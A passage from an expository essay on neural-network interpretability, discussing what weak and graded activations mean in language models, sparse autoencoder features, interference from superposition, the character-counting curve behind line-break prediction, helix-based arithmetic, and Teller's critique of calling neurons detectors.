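The simplest common rule, ReLU, replaces every negative total with zero. This is the rule that prevents InceptionV1's curve neurons from signalling suppression.

Newer models mostly use smoother rules. One of them, called SiLU or Swish, converts a total $x$ into

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A total of 3 becomes 2.86, and a total of −0.5 becomes −0.19. Very negative totals shrink towards zero, so −5 becomes −0.03. Because the curve dips and then rises again, small negative outputs are ambiguous. For example, a total of −2.5 also gives −0.19. Another rule, GELU, has a similar shape but a shallower dip.

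Many models also multiply the result by a second weighted sum of the same inputs. If $g$ is the first sum, called the gate, and $u$ is the second, the neuron's output is $\mathrm{SiLU}(g) \times u$. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) points out that this output can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. With a gate of 3 and a second sum of −2, the output is −5.7. If the gate falls to −0.5, the output becomes 0.38, which is weak and has the opposite sign. A weak output can therefore mean that the gate is nearly closed or that the second sum is small.

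Weak activations are common in language models, and engineers have tried deleting them to save computing time. In *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024) set the 40 to 50 per cent of activations closest to zero to exactly zero throughout several Llama and Mistral models. Performance barely suffered. If the activations follow a bell curve around zero, the half closest to zero contains only 7 per cent of the sum of their squares, so deleting that half barely changes the total signal. However, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Prox* that earlier methods of this kind lost substantial quality at high rates of deletion.

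These experiments suggest that language models can work without many of their smallest values. But a neuron's value may be small compared with its neighbours' and still not be weak for that neuron. Removing small values could erase the whole range of a neuron that never exceeds 0.5, while a neuron that often reaches 20 would keep most of its partial responses.

A small average loss in performance can also hide damage to a specific ability. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) describes an experiment that set only the negative totals of a small group of neurons to zero, in effect turning them into ReLU neurons. The models became much worse at predicting text and at tests of grammar. Doing the same to many more neurons outside the group left grammar largely intact, even when the overall damage to prediction was the same. In these few neurons, the negative values that ReLU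 would discard help the model process grammar.

### Ranges within one neuron

A neuron can also respond to different subjects at different levels. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, studied this in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. They used "neuron" to mean one number in the list that a layer produces for a token, and worked mainly with the second-to-last layer. These numbers can be positive or negative, so the weakest response is in the middle of the range.

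When the researchers plotted a neuron's values separately for each subject, each set roughly followed a bell curve. In Llama, neuron 1525 had values near its technology-news average on articles about microchips, lower values on technology stories that touched on sport or world affairs, and higher values on stories about business. A language model identified these themes, but it was given the category labels and the part of the range each example came from, so its descriptions are weak evidence.

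The measured overlap between subjects varies widely, although the abstract describes it as "minimal". In BERT, 86 per cent of comparisons between encyclopedia topics had an overlap below 25 per cent. In Llama, only 4 per cent of comparisons between emotions had an overlap that low, and 42 per cent had an overlap above 75 per cent.

To test whether the ranges matter, Haider and colleagues selected the neurons with the largest average values for a subject (30 per cent of the layer in Llama and 50 per cent in the other models). They then set each of these neurons to zero, either on every input or only when its value fell within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for that subject. The table gives the average change in classification accuracy, in percentage points.

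| Model and texts | Target subject, whole neuron | Target subject, range | Other subjects, whole neuron | Other subjects, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

Masking the range removed the target subject almost as completely as masking the whole neuron. It also did less harm to the other subjects, except in BERT, where neither method reduced accuracy on them. Llama's ordinary predictions suffered less too. With the news categories, masking whole neurons raised Llama's perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, from 7.0 to 12.8, while masking ranges raised it to 8.0.

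The ranges are wide, and in Llama they separate subjects poorly. A range of 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average covers about 99 per cent of a bell curve. If two subjects have equally wide curves with averages one standard deviation apart, the range for one also covers 93 per cent of the other. With averages four standard deviations apart, it covers 7 per cent. This overlap would explain why Llama lost so much accuracy on the subjects the researchers were trying to protect.

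Range masking also changes fewer values, so it would have some advantage even if the ranges had no meaning. Comparing it with masking an unrelated but equally common range would show how much of the advantage comes from changing fewer values. The results are reasonable evidence that a neuron's values outside one subject's range help with other subjects. They provide less evidence about weak activations, because a subject's range can lie anywhere on the scale, including at the top.

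### What sparse autoencoder features respond to weakly

Sparse autoencoders should reduce this mixing by giving each subject its own feature. In the first large studies, the AI company Anthropic found that this worked much better for strong activations than for weak ones.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One of the 4,096 features in their main autoencoder responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens. Arabic script made up 25 per cent of the tokens that barely activated the feature and 98 per cent of those that activated it above 5.

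When the feature is barely active, Arabic script is still less likely than not, but it is about 190 times as common as in the text as a whole. Weak activation therefore carries a lot of information about whether the text is in Arabic script. This fits Barlow's idea that a unit's activity measures certainty.

Some apparent errors also came from the test. A DNA feature often disagreed with a simple program that looked for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. When Bricken and colleagues examined examples from several levels of activation, the feature was right in all but two of the disagreements. For instance, it recognised sequences broken up by spaces, which the program missed.

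A member of the team then scored examples from the whole range of activation without knowing whether they came from features or neurons. Examples with stronger activations fitted the proposed descriptions better. Bricken and colleagues suggested that a learned feature might point in a slightly different direction from the one the model uses, which would matter most when the activation is low.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found the same decline in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using autoencoders with up to 34 million features. They had another model rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features, chosen because they were easy to interpret. One feature's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while its weaker ones included references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A feature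 for transport infrastructure responded weakly to instructions about which holes to use for mechanical parts.

In more recent examples, the text that weakly activates a feature ranges from closely related to apparently unrelated. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that activates most strongly on nuclear weapons and more weakly on topics including troops and military attacks. Another feature responded weakly to the aircraft carrier Enterprise, apparently because a space shuttle had the same name. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) describe a feature that, in the top 70% of its range, responded to explanatory notes in Python programs. Its weaker activations had no clear theme.

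### How much depends on the weak activations

Templeton and colleagues reported that rounding small activations to zero could make features more specific without greatly increasing the autoencoder's reconstruction error. They did not expect very weak activations to be especially meaningful, and argued that the largest ones have the most impact on the model's behaviour.

Reconstruction error is a poor measure of whether later layers use weak activations, because it squares the differences. Removing an activation of 1 adds a hundredth as much squared error as removing an activation of 10, but a later neuron that responds in proportion to the activation would lose a tenth as much signal. Weak activations can also make up for their small size by being common, as they do in image networks.

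Haider and colleagues applied range masking to autoencoder features and measured the effect on a language model's predictions. For each encyclopedia topic, they masked 59 of the autoencoder's roughly 65,000 features. Masking these features entirely raised the model's perplexity by 6.2, while masking only their range for the topic raised it by 0.3. Both methods reduced the model's confidence in the target topic by about the same amount. The features' activity outside that range must therefore matter for other text, although some of this activity could be strong.

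How much weak activations matter also depends on why someone is interpreting the feature. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* considers using a "code error" feature as an alarm. A low threshold would set it off for many things that are not code errors, and a higher one would miss some real errors. A reader commenting on the post points out that ignoring weak activations also limits our understanding of later features. If a later feature adds together a bridge feature and a positive-sentiment feature, someone who has interpreted only the bridge feature's strong activations cannot explain what happens when both inputs are weak.

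### Autoencoders that discard weak activations

The earliest of these autoencoders kept most features at zero by adding a penalty for the total activation. This penalty also distorts the activations that remain. Suppose the best activation for reconstructing an input with one feature is $x$, and the autoencoder instead chooses the value $a$ that minimises

$$(x-a)^2 + \lambda a$$

The answer is $a = x - \lambda/2$, or zero if that would be negative. If $\lambda$ is 2, an activation of 10 falls to 9, an activation of 2 falls to 1, and an activation of 0.8 falls to zero. The penalty therefore shrinks weak activations by a much larger proportion than strong ones.

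*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measured this shrinkage by keeping the same features active and adjusting only how active they were. The adjustment closed 91 per cent of the reconstruction gap and raised the activations by nearly a quarter on average. A feature's exact activation in such an autoencoder therefore depends partly on the training method, so comparing it with a cell's firing rate needs some care.

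Newer designs avoid the penalty. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest activations for each token and sets the others to zero. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) gives typical values of $k$ as 32, 64 and 128. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold $\theta$ and applies the rule

$$J_\theta(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the activations before this step are 9, 6, 2 and 0.5, a JumpReLU autoencoder with a threshold of 1 keeps the first three unchanged, while a TopK autoencoder with $k = 2$ keeps only the 9 and the 6. If the activations are instead 3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, TopK keeps the 0.4 and JumpReLU removes it. TopK therefore discards activations that are weak compared with others on the same token, whether or not they are weak for the feature.

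A feature that either design has turned off may have had a small positive value before the cut-off. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examined features that had been active and then dropped out. When they dropped out, about 80 per cent had values close to zero before the cut-off, and few were negative. Counting features only as on or off hides the difference between a fading signal and an opposing one.

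An autoencoder that allows too few features to be active can also produce misleading weak activations. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used artificial data to show that such an autoencoder mixes features that tend to occur together. Suppose the Golden Gate Bridge usually appears in text about San Francisco, and the autoencoder learns a direction made of 0.9 parts bridge and 0.44 parts city. Text about the city alone would then activate the "bridge" feature at nearly half strength, even if the language model represented the bridge and the city with no overlap.

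### Does the exact value matter?

Quirke and colleagues tested how much information exact activations contain by restricting them to 0 or 1. They mostly used SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, and transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. The binary version selected the $k$ strongest features, then set all the positive ones to 1.

Replacing all of a feature's positive activations with one value inevitably loses some information. If they follow an exponential distribution, as those of the curve neuron in InceptionV1 did, replacing them with their average leaves half of the sum of their squares unexplained. The language model's predictions were worse when the researchers inserted binary transcoders than when they inserted continuous ones.

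In return, the average binary feature was easier to interpret. A language model described each feature using examples from across its range, then tried to identify which new texts would activate it. The binary features matched or beat the continuous ones on this test in every layer tested. After extra training, the binary versions were also better at identifying particular concepts from a few features in three of the four layers.

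The advantage disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to features that were active more often. Some of the binary transcoder's features were active extremely often, including one that fired on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning. None of the continuous features fired on more than 10 per cent. Quirke and colleagues suggested that the information normally stored in weak activations had moved into the binary transcoder's most active features. If so, the transcoder needed that information to reproduce the layer's output, even though people could not interpret it.

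The experiment makes each selected weak activation as strong as every other selected one instead of removing it, so it does not isolate the effect of weak activations. A fairer test would remove weak activations and leave strong ones at their exact values. Another would round the strong activations and keep the weak ones exact.

### A lesser degree or interference?

A weak activation could mean that the feature is present to a lesser degree, or that the model is less certain of it. It could also be interference, which arises when a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Their directions then cannot all be at right angles. As *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains, an active feature $i$ produces a false reading in feature $j$ of about

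$$a_i\,(\mathbf{f}_i \cdot \mathbf{f}_j)$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $\mathbf{f}_i$ and $\mathbf{f}_j$ are the two directions. The reading is zero only if the directions are at right angles.

Small overlaps between features can add up. In a space of 512 dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 typically overlap by about 0.04. If 20 unrelated features are each active at 5, together they add noise with a standard deviation of about 1 to the reading of another feature. This noise would hide a true activation of 1 but not one of 10.

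Interference alone can also make a feature look more specific as it becomes more active. Suppose a feature is present on 0.1 per cent of tokens, always with an activation above 4, and interference on the other tokens has a standard deviation of 1. The feature would be present for only about 4 per cent of the readings above 2, compared with 97 per cent of the readings above 4. The Arabic feature's rise from 25 to 98 per cent could therefore occur even if none of its weak activations were meaningful.

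The fact that weak activations often involve related ideas is little evidence that they carry usable information. If a model gives related ideas similar directions, the features for Alcatraz and the Golden Gate Bridge might have an overlap of 0.2. An activation of 10 for Alcatraz would then produce a reading of 2 for the bridge, whether or not the model treats Alcatraz as slightly bridge-like.

A model can reduce interference by applying its own threshold. In the same example, ignoring readings below 2 would remove about 98 per cent of the false ones, but also any genuine activation below 2. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that models treat sufficiently low activations as noise, or have a more sophisticated way of recognising noise later on.

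In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) describe a process that could make strong activations easier to distinguish from this noise. They studied concept vectors, directions that researchers fit to a known concept such as "car" or "joy". Even in the best layers, only about 40 per cent of a concept's tokens had higher activations than 98 per cent of other tokens. When they used a concept's activations to decide whether it appeared anywhere in an image or text, including more than the top 5 to 10 per cent made the results worse.

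They traced the strong tail to attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Some attention heads look for a concept and write it back into the tokens. In simplified form, a head changes token $i$'s activation from $s_i$ to

$$s_i + \lambda\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,s_j$$

where the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is proportional to $e^{\gamma s_i s_j}$, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the effect. A token that already has a high activation draws more heavily on other tokens with high activations. For example, take 97 tokens at 0 and three more at 1, 2 and 3, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. After one step, the 1 becomes 1.3, the 2 becomes 3.2 and the 3 becomes 4.5. The weak activation has fallen further behind the moderate one.

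This is good evidence that weak activations are unreliable for deciding whether a concept is present. But that task suits a detector, since a single strongly activating token is enough to show that the concept is there. Moderate activations might be more useful in an experiment that measured how joyful a text was.

### Experiments that separate the two

The most direct test is to vary either the idea's strength in the text or the interference from other features, while holding the other constant. An experimenter could vary how strongly a text expresses an idea, keep its other content the same, and see whether the activation changes with it. They could also remove the other active features from the model's activity. If interference caused the weak activation, it should change by the amount that the overlaps between features predict.

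Independently trained models should have different accidental overlaps between features, so comparing them provides a less direct test. Bricken and colleagues trained a second copy of their small model from a different random start and found another Arabic feature. The two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91, mostly because they were similar on Arabic text. At activations between 0 and 1, the second feature was more specific to Arabic than the first. At least some of the first feature's weak activations on other text were therefore peculiar to that model or its autoencoder. This suggests that they came from interference or a flaw in the autoencoder rather than from a lesser degree of "Arabic" in the text.

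Removing a feature's activation shows whether it helps the model. Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic feature in examples at two levels of activation, one about half the other. At both levels, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script, and only its predictions of punctuation shared with other scripts improved. The effect was smaller at the lower level, as expected of a graded signal. But the lower level is still far above the barely active range, so the result is stronger evidence that the model uses moderate activations than that it uses very weak ones.

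Weak activations caused by interference can influence later layers and change a model's output, so an effect on the output does not show that they carry useful information. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* describes how an attacker could activate many features that each overlap slightly with a target feature, until their combined interference changes the model's answer. The direction of the effect is better evidence. Weak activations probably carry useful information if removing them consistently makes predictions worse, and are probably noise if removing them makes predictions better.

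*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the connections in an artificial network that represents 128 features in only 16 dimensions, so the features overlap. The researchers knew which connections the task required and which existed only because of this overlap. When they removed connections in an order their method had learned, the network at one point performed better than it had with every connection in place. A comparable experiment on weak activations in a full language model would be harder to interpret, since nobody knows the model's true features in advance.

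Training a program to read information from weak activations would also not settle whether the model can use that information. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, selected neurons in language models that responded to statements about particular personality traits, then forced them to very high or very low values. This changed the answer of a separate program reading the model's activity up to about 80 per cent of the time, but changed the model's own answer at most about half the time. Even extreme activations can thus affect such a program more than they affect the model.

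## How does a language model read a quantity from overlapping features?

A partial response is easier to interpret when we know what quantity it might measure and which later parts of the model use that response. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found such a case in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how it predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and court rulings.

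The model receives tokens, which don't include a count of their letters. Suppose the earlier lines of a text stop at 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum", which would take the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line. If the sentence were about element 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit because it takes the line to only 46. To handle both cases, the model needs the number of characters so far, the width of the earlier lines and the length of a word it has not yet produced.

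The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

### Ten features for 150 counts

Gurnee and colleagues trained a 10-million-feature relative of the sparse autoencoder on Haiku. They averaged each feature's activation at every character count and found ten features, in early layers, whose activation rose and fell smoothly with the count. Two were active on the word "called", which ends at character 42. One responded mainly between 35 and 55 characters. The other responded mainly between 45 and 65, so it was already active just below its main range. Features for later positions covered wider ranges. Autoencoders of different sizes learned very similar ranges, so they are probably not an accident of training.

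At most counts, two neighbouring features are active, and their relative strength indicates the count. In a simplified version, one feature peaks at 40 characters and the next at 60. Between the peaks, their activations at count $c$ are

$$\cos\varphi \quad\text{and}\quad \sin\varphi, \qquad \varphi = 90^\circ \times \frac{c-40}{20}$$

At 45 characters, the first feature's activation is 0.92 and the second's is 0.38. The first would also be 0.92 at 35 characters, but the second distinguishes the two cases, as with orientation cells.

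### From features to a curve

Each active feature adds its own direction, scaled by its activation, to the model's list of numbers for the token. In the simplified example, if the two directions are at right angles, their sum moves along a quarter of a circle as the count rises from 40 to 60. The next pair of features continues the path in a new direction. Together, the ten features trace one long curve, and the position along it gives the count. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the distance from the origin as the model's confidence in that count.

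They also found the curve without using the features, by averaging the model's activity at each of the 150 counts. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation among the averages, and in the first three the curve looks like a helix. A version rebuilt from the ten features alone followed it closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinct while taking up a moderate amount of the model's space. A straight line could also store the count, but to keep 41 and 42 as far apart as 1 and 2, the model would have to place 150 about 150 times as far out as 1. The model's layers repeatedly rescale their inputs, which would squeeze the counts on such a long line together. Using a separate direction for each of the 150 counts would take up too much space.

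Packing many values into a few dimensions causes interference, so even in this orderly code, some partial responses are side effects of the packing. Nearby counts have similar directions, more distant counts have partly opposite ones, and counts further away still have slightly similar ones again. A probe that Gurnee and colleagues trained to recognise one count therefore also responded weakly to some distant counts.

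### Comparing the count with the line width

A second family of features, active on the line-break tokens, represents the width of the line that just ended. Attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads compare this width with the current count. An attention head calculates a "query" from the current token and a "key" from each earlier token, and takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys best match the query. In boundary heads, the query contains the count and the key contains the width.

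Before a boundary head acts, the directions for count and width are most alike when the two numbers are equal, but their similarity is only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 means identical. The head's weights rotate the two curves so that the similarity is almost 1, and shift them so that the best match occurs when the count is slightly less than the width. If each curve were a simple circle, the match between count $i$ and width $k$ would be

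$$\cos\big(\omega(k-i-\varepsilon)\big)$$

where $\omega$ is the angle per character and $\varepsilon$ is the shift. With a shift of 8, the match is perfect for a count of 42 and a width of 50, and also for a count of 92 and a width of 100. One head can thus detect the approaching end of a line at any width. A straight-line code could not do this, because the match would be the product of the two numbers. A count of 90 in a line of 150 would then score far higher than 42 in a line of 50, although it is much further from the end.

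The model uses several boundary heads, each with a different shift. One head gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining, but the other heads' outputs differ between those two cases. The sum of their outputs forms another curve, mostly in two dimensions, that separates all the relevant distances from the end of the line. The heads therefore read one set of graded responses and act as a new set of overlapping filters for later layers.

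### Will the next word fit?

Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the likely next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. If $i$ characters remain and the word needs $j$, the word fits when $i - j \geq 0$. This arrangement lets a flat boundary separate the words that fit from those that do not. In the example, 8 characters remain, so "tin" fits because it needs 4 with its space, but "aluminum" does not because it needs 9.

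Gurnee and colleagues calculated such a boundary from average activity in three dimensions and tested it on real text. In 91 per cent of comparisons, the boundary gave a higher score to a place that needed a line break than to one that did not. Some errors arise because Haiku sometimes guesses the next word wrong.

Some features combine the two quantities. One kind becomes active only when the likely next word is too long to fit on the line, and raises the probability of a line break. Another becomes active when the word just fits, and lowers that probability. These late features are closer to detectors, since a line must either break or continue, but they depend on graded estimates from earlier layers.

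### Changing the count

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, the researchers removed the curve's dimensions from one early layer. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. The researchers then altered the count at the end of the "aluminum" sentence by subtracting the average activity for 42 characters and adding the average for another count. Changing only the curve's six dimensions in three early layers was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Changing the two dimensions for characters remaining had similar effects.

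They also disrupted the count by changing the text. Some of the heads that help with counting normally attend from one line break to the previous one. In records of changes to computer code, the same heads attend to the marker "@@", which can indicate a new starting point. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" sentence without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it and the predicted line break was disrupted. They tried 180 pairs of characters. Most lowered the probability of a break, originally 0.79, but left it as the most likely prediction. The few that disrupted it severely were mostly symbols from code, and pairs that drew more attention away from the previous line break tended to have larger effects.

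These interventions are strong evidence that later layers use the count, but they change strong and weak activations together. An on-or-off version of the ten features would still carry some information. If exactly two neighbouring features were always active, the pattern would divide 150 counts into nine ranges of about 17 characters, and rounding alone would give a typical error of about 5 characters. Probes that read the graded activity after an early layer also had a typical error of 5. If the two errors were independent, rounding would raise the total to about 7. The larger error could matter when the choice is between "tin" and "aluminum", which differ in length by five characters.

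### Ten features or one curve?

Gurnee and colleagues treat the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same activity. The count can be described by which features are active and how strongly, or by a position on the curve.

The features made it possible to find the mechanism. The team first tried to train probes for quantities they expected the model to represent, but made little progress because they did not know to separate the current count from the line width. Training an autoencoder does not require guessing the quantities in advance. But the examples that activated the features most strongly were confusing, because dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks. The researchers understood what the features did only when they plotted the features' activity against known counts and widths.

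The curve makes the comparison easier to understand. With ten features for the count and ten for the width, a feature-by-feature description of a boundary head would list up to 100 interactions, while the geometric description needs only a rotation and a shift. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of the first description a "complexity tax". To avoid it, a researcher has to know which quantity to plot, which is much harder for a concept that is difficult to measure.

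The curve also helps explain how the model counts. Five attention heads in the first layer each roughly estimate the count from the number of recent tokens and whether they are long or short. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, but the sum of the outputs is curved. Their combined estimate accounts for 93 per cent of the variation in the true count, and adding heads from the next layer raises this to 97 per cent.

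### The count in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves in several models with public weights. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, many autoencoder features had hill-shaped responses to character position, and the peaks of the top 20 covered almost the whole line. GPT-2 XL predicted only 19.7 per cent of line breaks, while the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 per cent, so the ability depended on more than size. These probes showed where the information was present but did not show whether the models used it.

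Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested causally whether Llama-3.1-8B uses its count curve. Removing the three dimensions that contained most of the curve greatly increased the model's errors, whereas removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. They then trained the model to make the curve more like a perfect helix, without training it on the correct line breaks. This reduced its average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks.

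Most of the improvement must have come from changes outside the helix's three dimensions, because the error fell only to 12.9 when Todd and colleagues copied just the cleaner helix from the retrained model into the original. The model cannot break lines well without the curve, but a more exact position on the curve is not enough to make the rest of the model use it better.

The curve also becomes useful during training. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a small model trained to predict line breaks, which developed a curve for the count as its predictions became accurate. Removing the curve's dimensions early in training had no effect.

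### Numbers on a helix

Addition requires a model to combine two quantities and produce a third. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They modelled the activity for a number $a$ as a weighted combination of

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad\text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

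The first term is a line and each pair of waves is a circle, so together they form a helix with several periods. The circle with period 100 gives the number's rough size, while the one with period 10 gives its last digit. An error of 10 degrees shifts the estimate by almost 3 on the first circle but by less than 0.3 on the second. The first circle could therefore show that the number is near 22, and the second that it ends in 2.

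Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models add numbers by adding angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. On the circle with period 10, 18 is at 288 degrees and 4 is at 144. The total is 432 degrees, or one full turn plus 72 degrees. The angle 72 degrees represents 2, the last digit of 22.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" describes giving GPT-J a prompt with the wrong first number and inserting activity for the right one. At the best layer, inserting the model's real activity raised the correct answer's score by 8.34. The fitted helix, with only nine terms, raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms by 3.09. The helix did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it probably does not capture everything the model represents about a number. The researchers also could not isolate the exact step that turns two helices into the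 helix for the sum.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found part of that step in Llama-3.1-8B. They identified 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of one layer, whose activity rises and falls with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the others in the layer lowered it only to 86 per cent.

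The model adds the directions of the neurons with a given period, weighted by their activity, and the sum points to the answer's position on the circle for that period. A neuron's moderate response matters because it changes where the sum points. When the researchers removed the two neurons with period 2, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

### Days and months on a circle

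Days and months repeat, so a circle seems a natural way to represent them. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues grouped autoencoder features with similar directions and found groups that arranged the days and months in circles. They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Moving the activity to another day's position on the circle, and setting the rest of the layer's activity to its average, changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing all of the layer's activity. Later layers therefore use the angle on the circle to identify the day named in the question.

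Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving around the circle. When they copied the relevant activity into an ordinary addition problem, the model often answered 14. It used the same 28 neurons as for addition, and a circle for the answer appeared only several layers after the sum. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, because the model could read August from a circle and then convert it to 8. GPT-2 also has circles for days and months but almost always failed these questions, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it.

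Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" shifted the activity slightly towards Tuesday, as if positions along the circle also represented times between days. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B too, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activity halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

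Sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", did not fill the gaps between days either. The activity stayed near the angle of one day but moved towards the centre of the circle, which is consistent with Barlow's proposal that a weaker response means less certainty. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activity steadily around the circle in an early layer, the model's behaviour changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. They concluded that the circle contains seven separate states, but acknowledged that a concept with only seven values is especially likely to look this way. Character counts are a better case for a continuous code, because ordinary text produces every count along the curve.

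### Features that are not quantities

Graded coding suits counts, numbers and dates because they have an order, and neighbouring values often call for similar behaviour. A line with 8 characters left is much like a line with 9. A feature that responds to Arabic script or to the Golden Gate Bridge may have no comparable scale, so a weak activation need not represent a position between two neighbouring values.

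Engels and colleagues found few other circles or curves of this kind. They ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features by how hard each was to split into simpler parts. The groups for days, years and months came 9th, 15th and 28th, but most of the other high-ranking groups had no clear interpretation. They could not tell whether such features are rare or their method had missed them.

Researchers have also looked for curves mainly for quantities they could already measure. In the line-break study, Gurnee and colleagues used a curve to describe the length of the next word, but used ordinary features to explain why that word was "aluminum".

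## What does a unit represent if it responds to many things?

In the line-break study, the researchers could say what the features represented because they knew what activated them and which attention heads used them. For most units, researchers know only what activates them, and they usually conclude that a unit represents whatever activates it most strongly. But a cell that fires fastest for vertical bars also fires for tilted bars, faint bars and perhaps some textures, so researchers need a reason to say it represents vertical bars and not the rest.

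### The 570-nanometre fallacy

In *Linking Propositions* (1984), the vision scientist Davida Teller argued that this inference rests on an unstated assumption that a neuron's role is to signal the stimulus that makes it respond most strongly. Nobody makes this assumption about the cones, the eye's colour receptors. One type of cone is most sensitive to light with a wavelength of about 570 nanometres. If it absorbs 500-nanometre light 40 per cent as readily, then 250 units of that light affect it exactly as much as 100 units of 570-nanometre light. Vision scientists therefore say that the cone's response alone cannot separate wavelength from intensity, and that colour vision depends on comparing the responses of different types of cone. Teller thought that calling a cortical cell a vertical-bar detector was the same fallacy as calling this cone a 570-nanometre detector.

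All the stimuli that produce the same response in a cell form what Teller called an equivalence class. Peter Lennie and Anthony Movshon looked for such classes in the cat's visual cortex by showing cells gratings of many orientations and spatial frequencies, each at several contrasts. They found sets of different gratings that produced identical responses.

A defender of detectors could reply that a bright enough light of almost any visible wavelength can match a cone's response to a dim 570-nanometre light, whereas the contrast of a stimulus driving a cortical cell cannot exceed 100 per cent. Suppose that lower contrast scales down the rate of the earlier example cell, which has a peak of 50 spikes per second and a tuning width of 20 degrees. A rate of 20 could then come from a bar tilted up to 27 degrees from vertical, but a rate of 45 could only come from a bar within 9 degrees. Strong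 responses have smaller equivalence classes, which is a good reason to trust them more, but it does not follow that later stages ignore weaker ones.

Teller argued that calling a cell a detector implies that most stimuli do not affect it, that the effective stimuli are few and alike, and that later cells respond only to whether it is firing or silent. Many units do not meet the first two conditions. Images push non-sparse V4 cells both above and below their baselines, and the image-network neuron that responds most to snow also responds to dogs. There is much less evidence about how moderate firing rates affect later cells in the brain. Teller was convinced that every firing rate matters, but acknowledged a "virtual absence of data".

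In colour vision, too, a resting response can carry information. In the standard theory, one channel signals red or green and another signals yellow or blue. We see pure yellow when the red–green channel is at its null point, so the absence of a response in that channel is part of the code for yellow. We would miss this if we considered only the strongest responses.

### What could give a response its content?

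Philosophers call what a state represents its content. A state's causes alone cannot determine its content because there are too many of them. As Eliasmith (2000) points out in *How Neurons Mean*, when a dog causes someone's "dog" state, so do the dog's ancestors and the photons that reach the retina. A theory of content also has to explain error, such as how a state can be about a dog when a cat caused it.

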